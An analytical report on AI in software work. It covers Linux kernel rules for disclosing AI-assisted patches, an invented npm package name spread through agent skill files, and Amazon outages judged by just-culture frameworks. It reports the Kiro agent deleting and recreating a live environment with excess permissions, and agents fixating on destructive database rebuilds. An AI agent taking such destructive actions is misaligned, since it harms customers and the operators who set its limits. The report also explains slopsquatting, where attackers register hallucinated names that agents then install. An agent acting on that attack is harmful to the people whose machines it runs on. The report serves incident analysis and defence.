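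A commenter called excors made the best case for disclosure. Reviewers learn from years of debugging which mistakes well-meaning people make, and they look for those. A model may instead invent a whole programming interface and write a tidy, well-documented patch that uses it. Excors also worried that models would increase the number of patches while leaving fewer junior developers with the understanding to become reviewers. Another reader thought that checking a model's output might teach juniors to review sooner.

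The two sides were partly answering different questions. If Levin answers for the patch, we know whom to ask when it fails. But Rostedt still has to decide beforehand how closely to read it, and he said he would have used the knowledge that an AI wrote it. However, a person could also have made the mistake of losing the marking. And if maintainers read declared AI patches more sceptically, or leave them until last, honest submitters are worse off and people have a reason to say nothing.

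### From a proposed tag to an adopted rule

Soon after Levin's talk, the developer David Alan Gilbert proposed adding a "Generated-by" line to changelogs to name any tool that had created a patch, including older tools such as Coccinelle. Levin preferred the existing "Co-developed-by" line, as long as the AI did not sign off on the patch. Others suggested "Assisted-by", which the project eventually chose.

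*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) records the reasons people gave for a permanent tag. Kees Cook thought it would help anyone who needed to find every patch from a particular tool. Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart wanted to trace copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information was "only relevant during the review" and that a permanent tag would be free advertising.

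They also had to decide how much AI help should require disclosure. Rostedt suggested requiring it whenever AI "creates any algorithm for you". Levin might not have had to disclose anything under that rule, since his patch only replaced handwritten code with library calls and created no new algorithm.

At a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, developers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that people should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that a written policy followed in Linux 7.0. Torvalds merged the policy in February 2026, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

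The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, the broader of the two policy documents, applies when a tool created a meaningful part of a contribution, including its changelog. It exempts spelling corrections and simple code completion. Submitters must understand everything they send and be able to defend it. They should also explain which tools they used, for which parts, with what prompts, and how they tested the result. Maintainers get no new duties and may treat the patch like any other, ask for more tests or a fuller explanation, review it after human-written patches, or reject it.

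The other document, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line. The human submitter must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it, and should add an Assisted-by tag. A later version sets out steps for bugs that an AI finds. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not do, but it must never send anything itself.

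Levin had already met most of these requirements in March 2025. He reviewed the patch, tested it, signed it himself and could discuss it with authority. Only the disclosure requirement would have given Rostedt new information.

### The tag loses its details, then its place

The Assisted-by tag originally named the AI tool and its model version. In July 2026, *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) cut it to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that the details advertised proprietary products and added little useful information. Developers could then no longer use the tag to find every patch from a faulty model, which Cook had wanted to make possible. In a version posted for discussion, *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026), Brauner argued that reviewers would still know from the short tag to be careful. But he would have preferred to abolish the disclosure rule, because most people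 other than core contributors ignored it.

The next day Jeff Layton proposed doing so and complained that nobody knew what the information was for (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Uneven compliance also makes the tag misleading. If careful developers declare their AI use and careless ones don't, reviewers who rely on the tag will spend their extra attention on the careful developers' patches. Chehab (2026) suggested that an AI reviewer might identify generated patches more reliably than their authors would. He also wanted a rule that a human must understand exactly what each patch does and why.

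In September Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted that the kernel already had a tag for disclosing AI use, which could help show whether he was right. Apparently nobody had counted the tagged patches, and because so many people left the tag out, a count would have given only a minimum for AI use.

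In October maintainers agreed to remove the requirement. But LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that they "still want to know about how a patch was created". They suggested that submitters put this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) made the change sound like an end to disclosure.

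A cover letter reaches reviewers but does not normally become part of a patch's changelog, so the change favours Kicinski's view, that disclosure is for review, over the wish to trace patches years later. LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. That is true of any search across the whole kernel, but the history of a single patch often links to the original emails, as it does for Levin's, so an investigator could still find a disclosure if the author had made one. A note in the email would have been enough for Rostedt, but Levin sent a single patch, and those usually have no cover letter.

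### A place where people are supposed to do the work

Greg Kroah-Hartman set a stricter rule for staging, the part of the kernel for drivers not yet up to the project's standards. In July 2026, a contributor who had sent him a series of 61 patches admitted using an LLM for ideas, some of the descriptions and part of the code. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that the patches should have carried the Assisted-by tag. He told the contributor to learn to do the work unaided first, since "it is you who is putting your name" to the submission.

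In August he announced that he would reject all LLM-generated patches for staging except fixes for real security bugs. Submitters had to test those fixes on the hardware that the driver controls and describe how they did so. Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* quotes his estimate that at least a third of the results from LLM searches for security problems are "flat out wrong or harmful".

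Kroah-Hartman's main reason was the training of newcomers rather than the quality of the code. Maintainers deliberately leave easy clean-up work in staging for newcomers to practise on, and they lose that practice if a model does it. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* points out that Kroah-Hartman himself uses AI to find bugs elsewhere in the kernel. If excors was right that AI could leave the kernel short of future reviewers, this rule addresses the problem more directly than any tag.

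The rule depends on maintainers recognising generated patches. Kroah-Hartman wrote that it is "VERY obvious" when people submit them, and warned against trying to trick him. He may well be right about beginners, whose patches can suddenly look more polished than their replies. But a maintainer never learns about the generated patches he failed to recognise. Rostedt did not know for certain that Levin's patch was generated, even though it looked like the work of a script.

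### AI reviewers

When someone at Levin's talk asked about using models to check patches before maintainers accepted them, Levin said this was still too expensive. Nine months later, Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list. Google, his employer, pays for the computing. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by October the kernel project was also using an AI from Meta for reviews.

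A program that compares the old and new lines doesn't have to consider Levin's reputation, so it might have detected the missing marking. But it might have classified the omission as trivial, or missed it for the same reason the model that wrote the patch did.

These tools also raise the question of who must respond to their comments. Within days of Sashiko's announcement, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to do so. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected. A study by Brian Exelbierd, summarised in LWN's *Exelbierd*, found that most of Sashiko's reviews discuss only the code that a patch changes, but those that go further often report several problems in the surrounding code. Under Morton's rule, someone submitting a small correction could therefore have to respond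 to comments about bugs that other people had left there years before.

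## An invented software package copied into 237 repositories

Levin's kernel patch needed approval from a maintainer whose job was to examine it. The instruction files that people now write for coding agents often reach users without such a review. In late 2025, one set of these files began to spread the name of a software package that did not exist. By January 2026, the name was in at least 237 code repositories.

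Developers call these instructions skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, that explains how to do a type of task, and sometimes scripts. An agent loads the skill when it judges that a task matches the skill's description. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) counted 3.8 million skill files in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub by July 2026.

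### From one commit to 237 repositories

On 17 October 2025 someone added 47 skills to the public repository wshobson/agents in a single commit. At least two of the skills contained commands beginning `npx react-codeshift`. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, later traced the invented package name to that commit. He writes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a language model wrote the skills and that he saw no sign that a person had reviewed them.

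The npx command fetches a program from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and runs it. These commands were supposed to update old code written for React, a library for building web pages. Two real tools that do this are jscodeshift, which applies automatic edits to many files, and react-codemod, a set of ready-made edits for React. The model had apparently merged their names. It also made up file paths inside the package that resembled those of the real tools.

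The mistake was visible in the file. SkillsCat's *react-modernization*, a marketplace listing for one of the copies, shows a command that installs jscodeshift just above one that runs react-codeshift. Someone who knew the tools might well have asked why the name changed.

About 100 of the copies were forks (copies of the whole repository) with the file still in its original place. One person put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Somebody translated it into Japanese, and somebody else replaced npx with bunx, a similar command, but kept the invented package name.

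The figure of 237 is probably too low, because GitHub's search omits most forks. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated audit, lists 2,347 forks of the source repository by February 2026, though some may have been made before the commit.

### What happened when someone registered the name

Eriksen registered react-codeshift on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package. Anyone else could have registered the name first, and an agent that followed the skill might then have run whatever they published. Nobody else had registered it, and no one was harmed.

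The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from mirrors and security scanners that fetch every new package. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill, because downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero. But twelve downloads are weak evidence, and some may have come from people typing the command or from slow scanners. Aikido sells products that detect such packages, so it benefits if the danger seems large, although Eriksen published the small numbers.

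Better evidence that agents act on such text came in August. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined files that websites publish for AI agents to read. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded test packages that would notify them when installed. A Fortune 500 company's systems installed one within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. AI may have invented some of the names, but others could have come from human error or from packages that had since been renamed.

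A missing package name in human-written documentation can draw far more traffic than react-codeshift did. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes how Aikido registered 128 missing names in all. One of them, openapi-generator-cli, is a shortened form of a real package's name and had 3,994 downloads in one week, or about 570 a day.

### Why nobody checked

A skill looks like documentation, which people skim because a mistake in it usually wastes only a few minutes of a reader's time. An agent, however, runs the commands in a skill. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), people actively edit skills, but many of the edits refine or complete the text, while verification remains underdeveloped.

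Each person who copied the file probably assumed that someone had tested it at the source. The repository was popular. Another marketplace listing, skills.sh's *react-modernization*, shows 36,800 GitHub stars beside the skill. But those stars are for a large collection, and someone who liked one skill in it may never have opened the others. The February audit also misread the stars, which then numbered about 21,000. It treated them as too many for a small React tool and suggested that someone might have faked them.

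Large companies copy untested commands too. Durnas writes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that in early 2024 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed models repeatedly recommending a Python package, huggingface-cli, that did not exist. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had pasted the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

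Using the skill did not necessarily reveal the fault either. Until January the command failed, but an agent that gets an error will often try something else, and the real tool was named one line earlier. The agent's user may therefore never have heard about the problem. In Leveson's terms, the feedback reached the agent but not anyone who could correct the file.

### How often models invent package names

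In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. For JavaScript alone, the range was 1.7% to 2.9%. Spracklen and colleagues had asked older models the same questions for a study presented in 2025 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

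Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Rates also vary with the prompt. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, measured 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to make models invent packages. None of the models Churilov tested could look anything up, and all have newer successors, so his rates may be too high for a current agent with access to the registry.

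An invented package name is more than a nuisance when it recurs, because someone can then register it in advance. *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* (Callahan, 2026) cites the 2025 study as finding that 58% of invented names came up again in repeated runs. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, which make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in his data but 42% of all mentions of invented names. He suspects that the models learned them from the same tutorials, which refer to packages by informal names.

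Only about 1% of these names were registered within six months, and Churilov found malware under one of them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### Who should have checked

The publisher of the 47 skills could have prevented all of the known spread. Looking up one name on npm takes less than a minute, and a short script could have checked every package in the files. The npm page for the real tool, *react-codemod*, gives commands that work. It would be unreasonable to expect a professional audit of files the publisher was giving away, but anyone who publishes commands for other people's agents to run should first run them at least once.

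If all the copiers had made the same one-minute check, they would have needed about four hours in total to achieve what the publisher could have done alone. Each copier could have stopped only their own copy and any made from it. The person with more than 30 repositories could have prevented about an eighth of the total. Someone who forks a large collection may not know that a particular skill is in it, which is a fair excuse until they use that skill. The person who changed npx to bunx has less of an excuse, because they edited the faulty command itself.

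An agent's operator, the person or company running it, could have protected their own machines but could not have slowed the spread. Eriksen recommends a setting that makes npx run only programs already installed, though it then takes a little time to install each tool deliberately. Asking the operator to approve each download is a weaker check, because the npx prompt shows a package's name and version but not who published it or when. Only the operator decides what an agent may do on their machine, so they have a duty to protect it even if everyone earlier in the chain was careful.

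The agent's maker could have intervened at two points. If the tool that wrote the skills had looked up each package, there would have been no invented name to copy. Eriksen did not identify the model, so we cannot say which company could have added this check. In the tests of eight models, supplying retrieved information cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to reduce the rate to zero by monitoring the model's output as it writes. A maker has to build such a check only once for all its users to benefit, though it may slow answers.

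Makers could also have their agents check a package before installing it. That would have left the 237 copies in place but made them less dangerous. An invented name passes a check that the package exists as soon as somebody registers it, so Raj and Sahu add a classifier that looks at the name and the package's registry record.

The registry had the least chance of stopping the spread, since the files were on GitHub and npm had no package by that name to examine. It could, however, have refused to let strangers register the name. npm already rejects names that closely resemble existing ones, but react-codeshift got through. The Python registry, PyPI, told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on his earlier list open to registration. Blocking the 104 names that all five models invented would cover 42% of the inventions in his test, but it would occasionally stop a developer from using one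 for a real project. The other 2,178 names are rarer and would be hard for a registry to predict.

### Corrections that do not reach the copies

Someone had corrected the skill by 16 February 2026, when Snyk's audit, *react-modernization* (2026), quoted commands that used jscodeshift. Implexa's *React Modernization* offered the corrected text in May, but SkillsCat was still offering a copy with the invented name in July, so the commands an agent received depended on where its operator had found the skill. Tessl's *react-modernization* lists a corrected copy in another project's test folder.

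When a package on a registry has a fault, its publisher can release a new version, and tools can tell users that they have the old one. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills circulate without version numbers or declared dependencies. Without a provenance record, a copy may be impossible to trace to its source, and the publisher has no list of people to warn.

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the edit histories of skills on GitHub to reconstruct who had copied from whom. Only 20.9% of copies picked up a later edit to their source. At that rate, about 50 of the 237 repositories would have received the correction. This is a rough estimate, because Seddik excluded forks, whose owners can more easily bring in changes from the original.

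Copied code had this problem before agents existed. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) found that only 4.3% of copied files recorded where they came from. One project kept a flaw from a copied compression library for nearly nine years after others had fixed it. Even so, between 47% and 84% of copies received security fixes, a much better result than Seddik's. This may be partly because people have more reason to adopt a security fix than an ordinary edit.

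Research findings are also hard to withdraw. In November 2026 Churilov lowered his published rates by about a fifth and cut his list of shared names from 127 to 104, mainly because he had counted some correct code as invented. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article from October, still gives the old figures. It also reports that 237 repositories automatically downloaded react-codeshift, but they had only contained its name.

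Seddik recommends that platforms distribute links to numbered versions of a skill rather than copies of it. A link that always fetched the newest text would deliver harmful edits as quickly as corrections. Snyk gave the corrected React skill a warning for much the same reason, since its commands download a script from the internet and run it each time. With a numbered version, users decide when to update, but they have to remember to do it.

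Reviewers could also catch bad skills before they spread. Seddik estimated that checking the 100 repositories most likely to become sources would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for checking the 100 with the most stars. Reviewers usually have time to do this because a new skill reaches few of its eventual users in the first week.

Eriksen's registration of the name react-codeshift was the measure that reached every copy at once. The command in any uncorrected file now leads to an empty package, and will for as long as he or Aikido controls that package.

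## Amazon's outages and how to judge the engineer who acted

The people who copied the React skill passed on an instruction without testing it. In March 2026, an Amazon engineer acted on an instruction from an AI tool, which had drawn it from an outdated page on the company's internal wiki. The shopping site then had an outage. Three months earlier, one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down after a coding agent deleted the environment it ran in.

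Amazon attributed both failures to user error. Whether that was fair depends partly on disputed facts and partly on how to judge a person whose mistake other people made possible.

### The December outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending, stopped working in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage two months later. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, four people familiar with the matter said the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes, and Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

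That can be a sensible way to repair a test system, because engineers can rebuild it from stored instructions and no customers are using it. On a live system, customers have no service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon replied a day later that the "brief" interruption was caused by user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The fault was in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a further explanation that Kiro normally requests authorization before it acts, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence.

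The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. It is possible both that Kiro chose to delete the environment and that the permissions allowed it to, and Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. The accounts differ in emphasis and on whether a second incident hit AWS. Amazon called the claim that one had "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

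Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### The March outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. The worst lasted six hours, during which shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). More than 22,000 users reported problems in what was probably the same outage (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment".

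Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, used part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to examine the outages. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault caused wide disruption, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone reportedly deleted that reference before the meeting. Roytburg credits the report of the deletion to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits CNBC.

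The next day Amazon published its own account, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from the outdated wiki. Amazon did not say which incident this was, so the engineer may have had nothing to do with the six-hour outage.

Amazon and the briefing note also described different things. If an engineer asks an AI tool for advice and then types in a change, that change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The note described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon described a single week. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting an exaggeration or removing something embarrassing, and no public evidence shows which.

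Amazon's claim that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because a wrong answer from an AI tool had started it. Amazon seems to have used "cause" to mean the reason the damage spread, since it added that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

The accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. According to Rogelberg, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement, and said in its statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* nevertheless presents the rule as fact, as does Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, an analysis for business leaders.

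Amazon may have considered the sign-off rule and dropped it. It may also have chosen a measure that did not single out AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents with plans for "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems. In judging the engineer, all that matters is whether a sign-off rule existed before the outage, and nobody claims one did.

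### Just culture and Reason's decision tree

James Reason, whose work on latent conditions applies to these cases, also wrote the standard account of just culture. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) argued that people must be able to report honest mistakes safely. But he called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserve sanctions, and colleagues would lose respect for a system that excused them.

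Reason's examples of safe reporting came from aviation. US pilots who broke a rule inadvertently could avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days, if the violation involved no crime or accident and they had a clean record for the previous five years. British Airways promised its crews something similar. They filed more than three times as many reports in 1995 as in 1990, and the number rated severe or high risk fell by two thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. These figures fit Reason's argument, although other changes at the airline could also explain them.

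To separate honest mistakes from culpable acts, Reason drew up a decision tree, which many organisations have adapted. An investigator works through it in order:

1. Did the person intend the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Did drugs or alcohol play a part, and if so, was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a procedure? If so, the investigator asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure may be reckless. If the procedure was bad, the organisation induced the violation.
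4. Would a comparable, competent person in the same situation probably have done the same? This is the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston. If the answer is no, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before calling the error negligent.
5. If the answer is yes, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history may call for training or counselling.

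Organisations have simplified the tree and added safeguards. *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart*, from the British railway operator Network Rail, reduces the questions to four tests, covering deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history, and lets investigators repeat them when new information appears. SwissPSA uses an adapted tree and instructs its managers to decide in the individual's favour when they are uncertain.

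The substitution test can mislead investigators in two ways. First, colleagues who know that an outage followed will tend to say they would have checked the advice. A fairer test would show ten engineers the same advice among other routine answers, without mentioning the outage, and count how many followed it. Second, a bad habit can spread through a whole team. If every engineer follows the tool without checking, each of them passes the test even though the practice is dangerous.

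### Risky habits, and who draws the line

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into hospitals, deals with shared habits more directly. He distinguishes three kinds of behaviour by what the person was aware of. Human error is an unintended slip or mistake. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose risk the person has stopped noticing or wrongly believes is justified, such as driving slightly over the speed limit every day. Reckless behaviour is consciously disregarding a substantial risk without a good reason. Marx recommends consoling people after an error, coaching them out of at-risk behaviour, and punishing recklessness.

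When a team has stopped checking its tools, a manager using Reason's tree would clear the individual, and a careless manager might leave it at that. Marx's at-risk category requires the manager to find out what rewards the habit and change it. There is some sign of this habit at Amazon, where an engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this was one anonymous person talking about code rather than advice.

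Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between an honest mistake and a culpable one, and that no chart can find it for them. They draw it using words such as "reckless" and "prudent", which need judgment every time, so a manager, a prosecutor and a fellow pilot can apply the same definition to the same act and disagree. Dekker therefore objects to searching for the line and argues that what matters is who gets to draw it.

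The British Airways promise illustrates his point. The airline promised to consider disciplining employees only if they had taken risks that "in the Company's opinion" no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. This left the airline to decide what was prudent, even when its own rota or training might have been at fault.

The tree is still useful despite Dekker's objection, because an investigator who has to answer its questions in order must at least ask about the procedures before judging the person. But the objection does mean that the same answers deserve more trust when they come from someone with nothing to lose. Reason recognised a version of this problem, and his conditions for good reporting included separating the department that collects reports from the people who can punish.

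### Postmortems without names

Software companies have their own version of just culture, the blameless postmortem. In 2012, John Allspaw described how it worked at Etsy, an online marketplace. Engineers whose actions contributed to an outage gave a detailed account of what they had seen, expected and done, and the company promised not to punish them for it. The method assumes that their actions made sense to them at the time, so a useful postmortem has to explain why.

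AWS calls its review process Correction of Error. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* says the process should not be used to assign blame or punish employees. Investigators write a timeline and then ask "why" about five times, applying each "why" to the previous answer. In the guide's example, the answers lead from the action that caused the fault to a typo, then to the lack of input validation, and eventually to the design of the tool. codevev's *Everyone’s Fault, Nobody’s Fault*, a newsletter about working at AWS, adds that the reports say "the engineer" instead of giving a name.

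That newsletter's title is close to the main criticism of the practice. Its author reassures engineers that a failure is "not just on you", because every change has at least one reviewer and several automated checks. That is true, but the reviewer can say the same. A company that treats every failure as a fault of the system can turn the problem of many hands into a policy and handle a careless engineer the same way as an unlucky one.

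AWS partly addresses this by requiring a responsible person and a due date for every item on the list of repairs, so someone is accountable for the fix even if no one is held responsible for the failure. This works well for a missing test, but less well when a decision by senior management is part of the cause, because the engineers who write the report can hardly assign a vice president to drop a target. Customers usually see none of this and have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

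Other critics think the process still focuses too much on finding mistakes. In Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about outages, says the name makes him grit his teeth. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) quotes his reason, which is that the name implies "incidents occur as a result of errors", and highlights his observation that live systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. Amazon's wiki presumably contains many outdated pages. Correcting the one that misled the engineer would not fix the others or whatever allowed a single wrong page to disrupt a shop.

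### The engineer who followed the wiki

Amazon has published little about the engineer in the March incident, so we do not know what the tool advised, what the engineer did with the advice, or whether anyone reviewed the change. In the table, we apply Reason's questions and separate what is public from what we have to assume.

| Question | Public | Assumed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the engineer intend harm? | Amazon called it an error | Nothing further | No |
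| Did drugs or alcohol play a part? | Nothing | They did not | No |
| Did the engineer knowingly break a procedure? | Treadwell reportedly wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not fully established | No rule required engineers to check the tool's advice | No |
| Would a comparable engineer probably have done the same? | The advice drew on the company's own wiki | It looked routine, and the tool did not show the page's age | Probably yes |
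| Did the engineer have a history of unsafe acts? | Nothing | No | No |

On these assumptions, the engineer made a blameless error. Amazon's statement that it has since updated its internal guidance gives some indirect support for the third row, because it suggests that the earlier guidance did not cover the problem clearly.

The fourth answer is the least certain, because it depends on what the advice was. Engineers look up routine settings all day, and few would confirm each one with another team. If the advice had been to delete a live database, most colleagues would have stopped to ask, and this engineer would fail the substitution test. The investigator would then ask about training. If the engineer was new to the team and nobody had told them which systems were live, the organisation would have induced the error. A veteran would have less excuse and might have been negligent.

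Applying Marx's categories would also require knowing whether the engineer had misjudged this one answer or had long since stopped checking any of them. Only the habit of not checking would call for coaching, though the outage would be the same in both cases.

### If the engineer had ignored a warning

Suppose the tool had shown the page's age and a note to confirm the procedure with the team that owned it, and a company rule required engineers to confirm. Suppose also that the engineer read the note but went ahead without confirming, to save ten minutes. The answer to the third question changes, because the engineer knowingly broke a procedure that was available, clear and easy to follow. Reason's tree classes this as a possible reckless violation. The engineer is no longer cleared because colleagues might have done the same, since the substitution test applies only to people who did not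 knowingly break a rule.

But suppose the tool attached the same note to every answer. An engineer who asked it twenty questions a day and spent ten minutes confirming each answer would lose more than three hours. Nobody could follow that rule and still do the job, so the organisation would have induced the violation. If nearly everyone ignores a warning, that is evidence that the rule is unworkable.

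Eric Brandwine, an engineer and vice president at Amazon Security, compared how people reach that point to working in an emergency room where the machines beep all day (interview quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). New staff run to every alarm, find the patient well, and gradually stop responding.

The engineer might also have missed the note because it was in small type below the answer. In that case there was no knowing violation, and an investigator would return to the substitution test and ask whether colleagues had noticed the note. Marx would also ask what the engineer thought about the risk. An engineer who understood that the advice could bring down the checkout page and didn't care was reckless, but one who assumed that the procedure had not changed in years was taking a risk without recognising it, and needs coaching rather than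 punishment.

We learn little from hearing that an engineer "ignored a warning" unless we also know how often the warning appeared and whether it was usually right.

### The wiki, the tool and the permissions

An investigator can put the same questions to the people whose earlier decisions the engineer relied on, though even less is public about them.

The wiki page once had an owner, who may have since changed teams. If Amazon had no rule for retiring old pages, the owner broke none by leaving it online, and would pass a substitution test because almost any engineer would have done the same. The page was less dangerous when only people read it. A reader could see the date, notice that it named a system the company no longer used, or ask the author. An AI tool can turn the same page into a direct answer without any of those cues. Like the refund function that retried with a different bank,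 the page became a latent condition partly because somebody else found a new use for it.

Whoever connected the tool to the wiki had a better chance to prevent the error. People who work at large companies know that the wikis are partly out of date, so this person could have foreseen that the tool would give some bad answers, even if not this one. The tool could have left out pages that nobody had edited for a year, or shown the source page's date and a link to it beside each answer. We do not know whether it did either. If it did neither, the person who connected it might still pass the substitution test, since many companies were connecting AI tools to their internal documents in the same way and Amazon's safeguards were reportedly incomplete. But they would have had a duty that the engineer did not, because one decision about the tool affects everyone who uses it.

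Other people were responsible for how far a mistake could spread. Amazon conceded in its statement that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Applying the change to a few machines first, or limiting what one engineer can alter alone, might have confined the damage. The public doesn't know whether anyone considered such a limit, or who decided against it.

Permissions matter even more in the December outage. Amazon said that the employee had broader permissions than expected, but did not say who had granted them. Employees at large companies do not normally set their own access to live systems. If an administrator configured the role, the "user error" may have been the administrator's rather than that of the engineer using Kiro. An engineer who did not know about the extra permissions would reasonably have expected the usual limits to stop anything drastic.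 But if the engineer knew and still let an agent work unsupervised on a live system, that was a risk colleagues might not have taken.

The decision tree works less well for these earlier decisions. Reason designed it for an unsafe act by a particular person at a particular time, but a wiki goes out of date because nobody updates it for years. Investigators can also apply the tree to each person involved and conclude that nobody deserves blame for the failure. That may be correct, but Amazon still has to repair the system, and someone there has to decide who will maintain the wiki.

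### What "user error" leaves out

AWS advises customers investigating an incident not to stop at human error. Its guide to Correction of Error tells them to ask why the error was possible. According to AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, a common mistake is to identify only human error as a cause, without providing training or automation to prevent it.

We can apply that method to the December outage. Cost Explorer failed because its environment no longer existed. According to the Financial Times, Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate it. Kiro could do so because a role gave it, or the employee running it, too much access. Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which suggests that nobody had to approve that access before. The public record doesn't explain why. Amazon publicly attributed the outage to the permissions and didn't address the agent's choice. But this was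 a press statement rather than an incident review, and the internal report may well have gone further.

Amazon is right that any tool with the same permissions could have caused the outage, but some tools are more likely than others to misuse them. Suppose a person with that role would delete a live environment in one repair out of 10,000, and an agent in one out of 500. The same excess access would then be twenty times as dangerous when given to the agent. The real rates are unknown, but Brandwine evidently thinks agents do tend to misuse access. In the June interview he described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. His remedy was to explain to the agent why this would cause an outage, because that worked better than simply forbidding it. Calling the outage "user error" gives nobody a reason to change how they instruct the agent in this way.

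Amazon also has a commercial interest in the "user error" label. It sells Kiro by subscription, and GeekWire noted that this makes any story about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. If Kiro deleted a customer's live system, the reasoning behind that label would also put the fault in the permissions the customer had set.

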